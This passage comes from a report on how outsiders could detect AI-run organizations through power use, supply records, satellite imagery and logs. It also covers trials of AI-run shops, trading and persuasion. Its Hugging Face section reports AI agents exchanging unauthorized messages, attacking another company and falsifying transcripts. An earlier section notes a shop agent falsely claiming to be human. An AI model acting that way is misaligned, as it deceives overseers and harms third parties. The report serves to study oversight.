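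The database also leaves out many sites by design. It mostly covers the United States, gives priority to the largest data centers and, with some exceptions, excludes those that opened before 2024. Many sites below 100 megawatts are missing, and together they could hold a large amount of computing capacity. An AI-run firm with a 15-megawatt building could easily be missing even if it hadn't tried to hide.

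Ownership figures strengthen the case. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing in the last quarter of 2025. By the end of March 2026, analysts had located 26 percent of the world total. Even if the five companies owned all of that, their chips at unlocated sites would make up 45 percent of the world total, so they would own at least three-fifths of the unlocated computing. If their share has not changed since, the same calculation for December gives at least 46 percent. These are listed companies with audited accounts, so their ownership of the chips is not in doubt, though they may not publish every address.

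The global count can reveal little about one organization. One percent of the March total is about 200,000 H100-equivalents. At 1.5 kilowatts each, that many H100s would draw 300 megawatts, and newer chips would need less. An undeclared data center of that size would fall within the count's margin of error, so investigators looking for one need the records of individual shipments.

### Following a server to the data center

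Suppose Larkfield buys servers that a manufacturer assembles in Taiwan for a building in another country.

| Stage | Record | What the buyer contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and server sale | Manufacturer's order, invoice and serial numbers | Name, payment and delivery address |
| Export licence, where required | Application and statement of final user | Description of who will use the servers and where |
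| Customs entry | Type of goods, value, origin and importer | Description and value, if the buyer is the importer |
| Freight | Waybill, weight, tracking scans and signature | Description of the goods and proof of receipt |
| Installation | Contractor's invoice, support contract, higher electricity use | The buyer's own inventory |

Several stages may leave no record. A server assembled and installed in the same country has no customs entry, and many exports need no licence. Customs categories also group AI servers with ordinary ones, so an entry may show a shipment's value but not which chips are inside.

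Supply records are a better way to track chip deliveries than watching for trucks. An Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell chips weighs about 1.4 metric tons and draws roughly 130 kilowatts. Filling a building with 15 megawatts of IT power would take about 115 racks. Eight trucks could deliver them, and a satellite that photographed the site once a day could miss every truck.

Comparing two countries' customs records can reveal shipments that one country did not record. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI says this gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The Chinese importers probably had little reason to misreport the goods to their own customs service, because the restrictions they were evading were American.

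The gap does not prove smuggling, because the two countries record trade differently. China generally records where goods were made, while Malaysia records where they are going next. A server made in Malaysia and shipped through Singapore could therefore appear as a Malaysian product in China's figures and as an export to Singapore in Malaysia's. If the whole $3.2 billion difference were H100 servers at about $35,000 per chip, it would amount to some 91,000 chips, enough for a data center of about 140 megawatts but less than half a percent of the world total in March 2026. Smuggling by other routes would add to this. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its estimate for China, so it probably counts them under some other owner.

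A criminal case in Texas provides firmer evidence of diversion. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping papers to disguise the goods and the recipients, and some of the chips were bound for China. Investigators traced more than $50 million in transfers from China that had helped pay for the scheme, using bank records that Hsu could not control.

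Police in Singapore began a similar investigation after an anonymous tip, according to the law minister, K. Shanmugam. In February 2025, prosecutors there charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would receive the equipment. The servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, had gone to Malaysia, and Shanmugam did not know whether that was their final destination. An AI-run organization would have fewer employees who could send such a tip, although drivers, suppliers and warehouse workers still could.

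### Which records the organization could alter

Larkfield's software could write anything in its own inventory, work logs and energy reports. It could also supply false information for documents that other people issue. Export licences, customs entries and a utility's file on a connection request all contain statements from the applicant, and an official stamp does not mean anyone has checked them. If Larkfield bought servers through a shell company, even an honest manufacturer would record the wrong customer.

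Larkfield could not ordinarily change the utility's meter readings, the manufacturer's sales ledger, the carrier's tracking scans or another country's trade statistics. But it could change how much electricity it draws through the meter. Using its own generators would lower the reading. Pointless computing would raise it, so a high electricity bill is better evidence of power use than of useful work. Wasting 10 megawatts all year would cost about $6 million at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, which a firm might willingly pay to impress investors.

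If Larkfield rented all its computing, none of the chip or utility records would name it. Only the cloud company's customer accounts would link Larkfield to the computing it used. Epoch AI notes that such arrangements are often secret, even when analysts know the data center well.

Outside records also lose much of their value if the supplier and the customer have the same owner, or if the same AI system keeps the records for both. An investigator should check who controls the supplier and get the data directly from the supplier. If Larkfield forwards a copy of an electricity bill, its software could have edited that copy.

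## Factories, robots, vehicles and ships

Outsiders can watch goods move without asking a supplier for its records. The methods differ mainly in how small an activity they can detect.

| Activity | Trace | Instrument | Smallest scale that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping | Radar echo from the hull | Free radar images | One ship of about 25 meters |
| Road freight | Trucks at highway speed | Free optical images | Traffic trends across a region |
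| Warehousing | Trucks and trailers at the docks | Commercial optical images | One parked truck |
| Retail | Customers' cars | Commercial optical images | A chain of many stores |
| Manufacturing | Freight, electricity, exhaust | Photographs, meters, gas sensors | One factory with its own meter |
| Construction | Cleared land, foundations, steel | Free images for earthworks, commercial ones for the building | One building |
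| Local delivery | Vans; drones' radio signals | Street cameras; radio receivers | One vehicle, at close range |

A factory goes through much the same visible stages of construction as the data centers at Ajman and Matador. Local delivery is the hardest to follow from space because vans are small and drones are even smaller. In the United States, however, most drones must broadcast an identification number and their position, much as ships do with AIS. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick up the signal, but normally only the authorities can look up the owner.

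### Ships with and without AIS

Radar can detect a ship that broadcasts nothing. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) used radar to measure how much shipping is missing from public AIS data. The study analyzed about 750,000 images from Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites, taken mainly between 2017 and 2021. The images covered about 15 percent of the ocean, where more than three-quarters of industrial activity at sea takes place.

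Metal hulls return much stronger echoes than water, so the program looked for pixels that passed this test:

pixel brightness > average of the surrounding water + *n* × its standard deviation

The value of *n* ranged from 14 to 24, depending on the satellite and the period. A neural network then removed false detections and estimated each ship's length, with a typical error of about 22 meters. To find out which detected ships were broadcasting, Paolo and colleagues used 53 billion AIS messages to work out where each broadcasting ship should have been when the satellite passed.

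Between 72 and 76 percent of industrial fishing vessels had no match in the AIS data, compared with 21 to 30 percent of transport and energy vessels, which matter more to a company moving goods. Many of those transport and energy vessels may have been broadcasting normally, because most were in parts of Asia where satellites receive AIS signals poorly. On every other continent, the unmatched share was below 20 percent. A missing match is therefore a reason to look further, but it isn't evidence that anyone switched off a transmitter.

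The radar detected more than 95 percent of ships longer than 50 meters and around 80 percent of those between 25 and 50 meters, but far fewer of the smaller ones. It did worse when ships were less than a kilometer apart, as they often are outside a busy port. A large container ship is several hundred meters long, so ocean freighters are rarely too small to detect. The gap between satellite passes is a bigger problem. The two satellites together passed over most coastal waters about every six days, and a ship traveling at 20 knots can cover more than 5,000 kilometers in that time.

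Radar also doesn't show a ship's name, so identifying the ship takes port records or a sharper image. The echoes don't show what a ship does either. Paolo and colleagues separated fishing vessels from others mostly by their surroundings, such as water depth and distance from port, along with their length. This method was about 90 percent accurate in tests, but it would not identify cargo.

With enough images, radar can also provide evidence that ships are absent. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, a 2022 study, imaged almost 1.2 million square kilometers and found no sign of a large hidden fleet in the waters of French Polynesia or Kiribati. The study also estimated how many vessels both radar and AIS had missed. The basic idea is to test the radar on ships that are broadcasting. If it detects 80 percent of them and also finds 40 silent ships, there are probably about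 50 silent ships in total, provided they are similar in size to the broadcasting ones.

Paolo and colleagues detected structures fixed to the seabed by taking the median of all radar images over six months. Ships disappear from the median image because they rarely occupy the same pixel in more than half of the images, while platforms remain. The team counted about 28,000 offshore structures at the end of 2021. An organization that built a platform at sea could hardly hide it from this method for long, though the radar would not show who owned it.

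### Trucks on highways and at the dock

Sentinel-2's free optical images can show that a truck is moving, though they are too coarse to show its shape. The motion produces a color offset, as it does with turning fans, because the satellite records red light about one second after blue. In that second, a truck traveling at 80 kilometers an hour moves 22 meters, so it appears as a short row of blue, green and red pixels.

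In *Detecting Moving Trucks on Roads Using Sentinel-2 Data*, Fisser, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) trained a program to find moving trucks in satellite images, using 2,500 examples from around the world. They tested it on another 350 and calculated its F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of trucks detected and has a maximum of 1. The average score was 0.74, with a range from 0.36 in Kenya to 0.88 in Poland.

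Fisser and colleagues then compared the program's counts with counts from 26 roadside stations in Germany, using 390 daily comparisons. The correlation was 0.82, although the program counted too few trucks on 81 percent of the dates. Part of that correlation probably comes from differences between busy and quiet roads, so it may overstate how well the method tracks changes on a single road. They recommend the method only for estimating relative traffic levels.

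A newer program was trained on automatically labeled data, with a small hand-labeled set for calibration. In December 2024, two Sentinel-2 satellites photographed the same places 30 seconds apart, so a bright spot on a highway in only one image was probably a vehicle. Buthmann, Poucin and Anger (2026) collected about 10,000 examples this way in *Detecting Moving Vehicles on Sentinel-2 Imagery Using Semi-Automatic Labeling*. The program's F1 score of 0.53 is not comparable with Fisser's because they scored individual pixels.

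The three researchers also ran the program on a year of satellite images of California, where more than 40,000 road sensors provide public data. The satellite and sensor figures both fell at weekends and in winter, but the satellite count for September 2023 was too low because clouds covered Los Angeles and other busy areas. All three researchers work for Kayrros, which sells satellite analysis, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

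These methods are good for large areas. ESA's *Monitoring trucks and trade from space* reports that an early version of Fisser's method found 11 percent less truck traffic across the European Union during the pandemic than in the three years before. The methods are of little use for tracking one company. If 20 trucks a day visit Larkfield's warehouse and each spends an hour on nearby highways, on average fewer than one is on those highways at any moment, among hundreds of others.

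The method can't detect trucks arriving at a loading dock. Fisser calculated that a 20-meter truck has to travel at about 54 kilometers an hour to be detectable, and no driver enters a yard that fast. Commercial images can show parked and slow-moving trucks. Duro, Bojor and Neubauer found that the WorldView-3 satellite, which records its color bands up to 0.4 seconds apart, can reveal vehicles moving faster than about 20 kilometers an hour.

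A photograph shows only the trucks present when it is taken, so the number of photographs matters as much as their quality. If each of Larkfield's 20 daily trucks spends an hour at the dock and they arrive at random over 24 hours, the average photograph would show 0.8 trucks, and 43 percent of photographs would show none. Thirty photographs would show about 25 trucks in total, give or take 5, which is enough to estimate the daily volume to within about 20 percent. An observer could then notice business doubling but not a 10 percent decline.

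It is much easier to check whether the warehouse has closed. If it were still running at that rate, the chance of seeing no trucks in 20 photographs would be less than one in 10 million. But this assumes that trucks arrive at all hours, whereas Sentinel-2 and many commercial satellites pass in the late morning. Scheduling software isn't limited to office hours, so it could send every truck at night for reasons other than concealment. Radar images taken after dark would help, and a camera on the public road could record every truck and its license plate.

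### Parked cars and company results

Investors already use car counts to check on companies before they publish their results. Katona, Painter and colleagues (2025), in *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data*, tested how well this works. Their data came from RS Metrics, a company that counts cars in satellite images, and covered 67,078 stores belonging to 44 American retailers between 2011 and 2017. They measured how full the parking lots were and compared each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier:

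fill rate = cars parked ÷ parking spaces

Satellite images of 1,210 Target stores in the third quarter of 2016 showed an average of 156,977 cars in 595,340 parking spaces, a fill rate of 26.4 percent. That was about 2 percent lower than the 26.9 percent of a year earlier.

When growth in a retailer's parking lot fill rate was 4.9 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, growth in sales at its existing stores was 0.8 points higher. Declines in the fill rate were nearly three times as informative as increases. Katona and colleagues also found that, over the three days around each earnings report, shares in the retailers whose fill rates had grown most returned 4.8 percentage points more than shares in those whose fill rates had fallen most.

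This is good evidence that the parking counts contain information about sales, but the simple correlation between parking growth and sales growth was only 0.38, so parking growth alone explained about 15 percent of the variation in sales growth. The images covered 58 percent of the average retailer's stores, were always taken between late morning and early afternoon, and could not show underground or multi-story parking.

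The method also needs many stores. One of the images shows 146 cars at a Target in Richmond, California. Even if shoppers arrived at random, that count would typically vary by about 12 cars, or 8 percent, from one photograph to the next, which is enough to hide a 2 percent decline. Averaging over 1,210 stores reduces the random error to about a quarter of a percent. An outsider watching a single AI-run shop could not average across stores.

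The car counts worked because shoppers drive to the store. RS Metrics left out spaces that employees might use. At a factory or a warehouse, nearly all the parked cars belong to employees, so the same count measures the size of the workforce rather than the amount of business.

### A factory without its workers

Several other common indicators measure people too. Commuter traffic depends on how many employees travel to work. Commercial phone location data comes mostly from apps on phones that people carry, so robots do not appear in it. Windows are lit at night largely because people need to see. All of these rise and fall with output as long as production needs workers, but they do not measure output directly.

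Suppose a factory makes bicycle frames with 1,000 workers in two shifts of 500. The owner replaces them with 500 robots and 40 technicians, 20 on each shift, without changing output or working hours. The figures below are rough assumptions, including 2 kilowatts per robot and four out of five employees driving to work.

| Indicator | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' cars during a shift | 400 | 16 | Falls |
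| Phones in the building | 500 | 20 | Falls |
| Water for toilets, showers and canteen | 50 m³ a day | 2 m³ a day | Falls |
| Lighting | 300 kW | 30 kW | Falls |
| Ventilation and air conditioning | 500 kW | 200 kW | Falls |
| Trucks carrying materials and products | 40 a day | 40 a day | Holds |
| Power for production machines | 2,000 kW | 2,000 kW | Holds |
| Power for robots | 0 | 1,000 kW | Rises |
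| Total electricity | 2,800 kW | 3,230 kW | Rises by 15% |

Truck traffic would hold steady along with production, because the factory still has to ship frames and receive metal. Exhaust from the paint ovens would also stay the same. An investor who followed only cars and phones would conclude that the factory had nearly closed, while one who followed only electricity might think that production had grown by 15 percent.

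Comparing the indicators is more useful than relying on any one of them. If the cars disappear while the trucks keep coming, the factory has probably automated, although the workers may have switched to a company bus. Even if it has automated, that doesn't show who makes the decisions. AI agents running the factory would barely change its electricity use. At the earlier estimate of 150 watts each, a hundred of them would add 15 kilowatts, or half a percent.

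The best-known unlit factory belongs to FANUC, a Japanese robot manufacturer. Since 2001, the company has used robots to build other robots at Oshino, near Mount Fuji. They reportedly produced about 50 a day and could run for up to 30 days without supervision. A FANUC vice president said in 2003 that the company turned off the heating and air conditioning as well as the lights.

An outsider would have struggled to recognize the dark factory from above. FANUC's headquarters are also at Oshino, so many employees' cars were parked on the site, and a single pixel in a satellite's night-light image would have combined the factory with neighboring buildings. A day's output would also have fit in one or two trucks, if the average robot weighed half a metric ton. The factory was human-run, since FANUC's executives decided what the robots would build.

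### How much physical work AI could direct today

Industrial robots are already common. About 5 million were in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59 percent of them in China.

Robots still work alongside many more people. The International Federation of Robotics' *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways* gives 267 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in Western Europe in 2024, 204 in North America and 131 in Asia. I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, lists 1,220 for South Korea and 449 for Germany. Even South Korea has about eight manufacturing employees for every robot. A few factories are nearly empty of people, but the national averages suggest that car counts are still informative about most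 of the others.

The number of robots also overstates how much AI controls. The federation defines an industrial robot as automatic and reprogrammable, but doesn't require it to make decisions. Many repeat movements an engineer set. An AI system could decide which parts they make and when, but it would need people or much more capable machines to rearrange the production line.

Mobile robots are more flexible. Vietnam Investment Review's *Professional service robot shipments expand 24 per cent globally* (2026), which carries the federation's announcement, reports sales of 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025. The figure comes from a sample of 238 suppliers, so the true total is probably higher. Many of these robots work indoors, where satellites cannot see them, but the trucks they load are visible.

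Driverless vehicles on public roads are much rarer. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, recalled the driving software in about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025. Driverless trucking was at an earlier stage. Aurora began driverless truck runs between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. A photograph of the cab would then have shown a person behind the wheel, even though software was driving.

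Humanoid robots do very little work so far. About 7,000 full-size ones were sold for commercial and professional use in 2025, and the federation says most current applications are specialized and often need a remote human operator. Many buyers were research institutions or companies collecting data to train AI, according to the federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, quoted in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Carmakers were each testing fewer than 100. Even if all 7,000 worked full time, they would equal only about 0.14 percent of the number of industrial robots in operation.

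For now, an AI-run organization that needs varied physical work will mostly have to hire people, as the AI-run shop in San Francisco does. Their cars and phones will show up in the usual data, so indicators that depend on people will keep working at many such organizations. These indicators will fail first at the most automated organizations, where outsiders may most want to know what is happening.

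### Hired carriers and factories

An organization can also pay other companies to make and move its goods. If Larkfield closed its warehouse and hired a logistics firm, roughly the same number of trucks would carry the same bicycle parts, but the truck registrations, the lease and the electricity account would be in the logistics firm's name. At sea, the AIS signal would identify the ship but not Larkfield.

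At a contract factory, an organization's trace is also mixed with those of other customers. Suppose Larkfield's orders make up 5 percent of a factory's production. If Larkfield doubled its orders, the factory's truck traffic would rise by 5 percent, far less than the 20 percent error of an estimate from 30 photographs. Larkfield could also exaggerate its production by showing investors pictures of the busy factory and claiming most of the output. The pictures would be genuine, and only the factory's order book could show that the claim was false.

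Shipping documents can restore the connection. US customs records for sea imports normally list the sender and the recipient, and data companies sell searchable copies. An outsider could search these for Larkfield, but importers can ask the government to keep their names confidential, and the records may list a freight agent instead of the real buyer. Goods that move by truck within one country leave no such public record.

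Hiring a human-run carrier would make Larkfield's freight harder to recognize from above, but investigators could check it more reliably if the carrier cooperated. The carrier keeps its own delivery records, and its drivers and dispatchers can say what they picked up and where they took it.

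## Trials and incidents in trading, software and persuasion

AI agents that hire a carrier still put trucks on the road, but when they trade, write software or talk to people, the work happens inside servers. Several trials and one serious security incident in 2025 and 2026 offer a way to test whether such work leaves any physical trace.

### AI-run shops

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes one of the first business trials, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in an office for about a month. The agent had to maintain the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. The shop was Anthropic's small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Passersby could not see any of this, and any boxes for the shop went to an office that already received deliveries.

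Outsiders know how the trial went because Anthropic told them. The shop lost money, and Anthropic employees goaded the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The agent also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. An observer at the refrigerator could have seen that this was false, but would have needed the accounts to discover the losses. The two companies made several changes for a second phase, including switching to a newer model.

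Andon Market, the San Francisco shop that the agent Luna manages, is easier to observe because it has a street address. The owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Andon Labs also has a café. Fortune (2026) reports that at both businesses, a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened résumés, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers.

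Luna hired two full-time workers for the shop, but Andon Labs is their formal employer. Payroll records would therefore identify the right company but not show that software had chosen the staff. A visit would not show it either. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a human store lead who greets customers and restocks the shelves.

Some of Luna's mistakes took physical form. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) names one in its title, and KTVU mentions other large, unnecessary orders and problems with employee schedules. Someone who watched the door for a few weeks might notice far more boxes going in than shopping bags coming out. According to the machine-written summary in the OECD entry on the shop, Luna also tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. If so, the attempt left nothing to see in San Francisco.

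Luna told KTVU that the shop could become profitable within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. An observer on the sidewalk could not tell who was right, because counting customers at one shop, like counting parked cars, gives only a noisy estimate of sales and no information about what Luna paid for the candles.

### A trading trial with real money

In late 2025, the AI lab Nof1 ran a public trading contest called Alpha Arena, with six models in its first season. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* says that each model received $10,000 to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, using only numerical data and without human intervention. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489. The other four lost between 42 and 59 percent. Together,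 the six accounts shrank from $60,000 to about $42,300.

A second contest lasted two weeks. The winner, an undisclosed model that turned out to be Grok 4.20, gained 12 percent on average across four competitions. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* quotes Nof1's founder, Jay Zhang, as claiming that all trades and model outputs are "100% verifiable".

The claim about trades is plausible. Hyperliquid records transactions on a public blockchain, so anyone who knows an account's address can recalculate its gains and losses. But the blockchain identifies only the account, so it can't prove that a model chose each trade or that nobody at Nof1 intervened. The model outputs are better evidence, though they come from Nof1.

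The physical trace was tiny. If each model made a decision every three minutes, and each decision used 4.9 watt-hours (the earlier estimate for a coding agent's request), the six models would together draw about 590 watts. That is less than a typical toaster draws, and the load would be spread across several companies' data centers.

### Porting Bun in 11 days

Bun is a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says that up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy would write or fix code, at least two others would look for mistakes, and another would apply the corrections. The work took 11 days, and Sumner estimates that three engineers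 who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Sumner is not a neutral witness, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he works there. He also supervised the agents closely, so this was not an AI-run project. But his account includes token counts, which allow a rough estimate of the energy. The agents processed 5.9 billion tokens of fresh input and 72 billion of cached input, and produced 690 million tokens of output. With Couch's factors from the earlier calculation, and token counts in millions:

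690 × 1,950 + 5,900 × 390 + 72,000 × 39 ≈ 6.5 million watt-hours

That is 6.5 megawatt-hours, or an average of 24 kilowatts over 11 days, about as much as 20 American households use. If 64 agents ran the whole time, each drew about 380 watts, within the range of the earlier estimates per agent. The model was a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, which may use more energy per token than Couch assumed. At five times the energy per token, the average would still be only about 120 kilowatts.

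Sumner also rented a computer from Amazon to store and test the code. It ran out of disk space and crashed several times, but probably nobody outside the building could have measured the effect. Three engineers driving to an office would have left a more visible trace, since they would have parked there almost 700 times in a year if each came in on 230 days.

Outsiders can check much of the account through software records. The agents made 6,502 changes, not counting merges, and the final version added just over a million lines. Sumner's hourly log shows that work stalled on May 6, falling from 695 changes between 10 and 11 a.m. to 19 between noon and 1 p.m. He blames the uneven pace on a slow disk setting that he had forgotten to change.

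Git, which stores this history, lets users set the dates on their own changes, so the log alone is not conclusive. The build records of Buildkite, an outside company whose service managed the automated tests, offer a separate timeline. Within two days of the first run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

Outsiders can also check the finished software. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, searched the Claude Code files on his own computer and found a reference to Bun 1.4.0. The latest official release was 1.3.14, so this supported Sumner's statement that Anthropic was already using the new version. The version number does not show who wrote the code, though. The number of agents and the token counts are even harder to check, because the company that supplies the computing also owns the customer.

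### Persuasion by text

Persuasion changes what people think, which no camera can record. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI persuades people, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human, then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

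AI shifted opinions by about 13 points relative to the control group. Every group of human persuaders did worse, even though the best performers in most groups could win cash prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, points | AI's lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
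| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters with AI in the same experiment, so the two figures don't add up to exactly 13.

Speed seems to explain most of AI's lead. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The accuracy of the claims mattered less. Participants who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

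The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Relative to the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence.

The experiments were large, randomized and preregistered, so they are fairly convincing evidence of immediate effects on paid volunteers chatting with strangers. But five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared.

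For an outside observer, the labor that AI replaces matters more than the size of the effect. A million 14-minute conversations would take people about 233,000 hours, or nearly 1,500 people working full time for a month. Outsiders could find their call centers or meet them going door to door. An AI giving six replies per conversation, at 0.34 watt-hours each, would use about 2 megawatt-hours in total. Over a month, that averages 2.8 kilowatts, about as much as a British electric kettle draws. At the top of Bahi's range for a short answer, it would be about 8 kilowatts.

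The people contacted by such a campaign are its best witnesses, but they may not know whether they are talking to an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their conversation partner was human. The researchers published their measurements and 24 example conversations but withheld the other conversations, partly because others could use them to train persuasion models. In a real campaign, a photograph of a data center would add nothing to the screenshots recipients could produce or the account records messaging companies could examine.

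### Discovering the Hugging Face intrusion

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company had detected the intrusion earlier that week but did not yet know who operated the agents.

The evidence of the intrusion was digital from the start. According to SecurityBrief UK, Hugging Face uses language models to sort unusual security signals from routine activity, and connecting several of these revealed the intrusion. Its investigators then had AI agents analyze a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoy activity.

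The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was using them in internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the company's security alert to July 19 and the connection with Hugging Face to July 20. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement the next day. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports, from a presentation OpenAI gave at a security conference, that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked and learned it was responsible for the attack when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

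Hugging Face's logs were enough to detect the activity, but attributing it required comparing them with OpenAI's information. OpenAI could have noticed the problem much earlier. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging unauthorized messages, but the people leading the security response in early July did not understand how significant this was.

OpenAI then invited outsiders to study the agents' behavior. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack.

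This is far more detail than any physical measurement could give, but the records had weaknesses. Agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale. Some relevant activity was missing from the data, and the investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI supplied the data and could redact non-public information, though METR says that, apart from cases noted in the report, it removed nothing important to the conclusions. Hugging Face's own logs are valuable partly because they came from another organization.

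Even perfect physical observation would probably have missed the attack. At 150 watts each, 1,200 agents would draw 180 kilowatts, a very small part of a large data center's load. More importantly, OpenAI had deliberately started these agents and expected them to use electricity, so a power meter could not have shown whether they were working on their assigned tests or attacking another company.

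### Three meanings of "no trace"

All of these activities used electricity and released heat, so the claim that they left no physical trace is literally false. But people who make the claim could mean any of three things, and each calls for a different response.

| Meaning | Example | What could help an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing outside the computer differs | Whether an agent was doing its assigned test or attacking Hugging Face | Logs, messages and witnesses |
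| The trace is too small to detect | One persuasive conversation, at about 2 watt-hours | Usually only records; sometimes a closer instrument |
| The trace is merged with other users' | The Bun port, at about 24 kilowatts in shared data centers | A separate meter or the operator's customer records |

Even when an activity leaves a physical trace, facts about it often leave none. The Alpha Arena models used electricity to trade, but an electricity meter could not show which one was winning. Nor could it show whether a persuasive claim was accurate. A better satellite would not help in either case, because there is no physical difference to measure.

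An activity's power use can be hard to detect because it is small or because it is mixed with that of other users. Picturing the activity alone in a building separates the two cases. A single conversation would still use too little power to distinguish from the lights and the refrigerator. The Bun port would show clearly on the building's electricity meter, so in a large data center it is hidden mainly by other users' consumption. Detection also depends on the instrument, since a satellite would struggle to detect 24 kilowatts even from a building with nothing else in it.

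Patient measurement rarely solves the problem of merging. Suppose all the agents that ported Bun used a 50-megawatt data center whose load varied randomly by 1 percent, or 500 kilowatts, from hour to hour. Averaging over *n* hours reduces the random error:

error = 500 kW ÷ √*n*

The port lasted about 264 hours, which gives an error of 31 kilowatts. That is more than the 24 kilowatts an observer would be looking for, even if the observer already knew the dates and the building's normal load. Other customers' workloads would also change over those 11 days.

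### The towers that fast trading needs

High-speed trading is the best-known exception to the invisibility of digital work. Many American futures trade in a data center in Aurora, Illinois, near Chicago, while the main stock exchanges run their computers in New Jersey, about 1,180 kilometers away. Prices in the two places tend to move together. A firm that learns of a change in one can profit by reaching the other first, so it wants the shortest possible delay:

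delay = distance × refractive index ÷ speed of light in a vacuum

A signal between the two markets would need 5.8 milliseconds through optical fiber, even if the cable ran in a straight line, because the glass has a refractive index of about 1.47. A radio signal needs only 3.9 milliseconds because the index of air is very close to 1. Trading firms and their suppliers therefore built chains of microwave antennas between the markets.

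Microwaves travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth's surface curves, so the signal needs relays. With one about every 50 kilometers, the route needs roughly two dozen towers, each with dishes visible from the road. The operators also need radio licences. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission publishes the locations of licensed microwave antennas, along with details such as their height and direction. Anyone can plot these on a map and look for an unusually straight chain from one exchange to another.

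Hobbyists have used licence records to trace trading networks. Alexandre Laumonier, a writer and publisher, used licences and site visits to map networks in Europe, including routes between London and Frankfurt. In 2018, Bob Van Valzah, an engineer in the Chicago area, investigated a tower with unusual shortwave antennas near the Aurora data center and used licence records to connect it with trading over much longer distances.

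These methods reveal a network's route and something about its capacity, but not the trades. Ownership can also be unclear, because a licence may be in the name of an unfamiliar subsidiary. Some network operators rent capacity to several trading firms, and observers can then see the towers easily but can't tell the customers' traces apart.

People design most high-speed trading strategies, so the towers are not evidence of an AI-run organization. A firm like the Alpha Arena traders would not need them, because if a language model takes four seconds to decide, saving two milliseconds makes it only 0.05 percent faster. An AI-run firm would have a reason to build or rent such links if its agents wrote and supervised high-speed algorithms.

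### When digital work becomes visible

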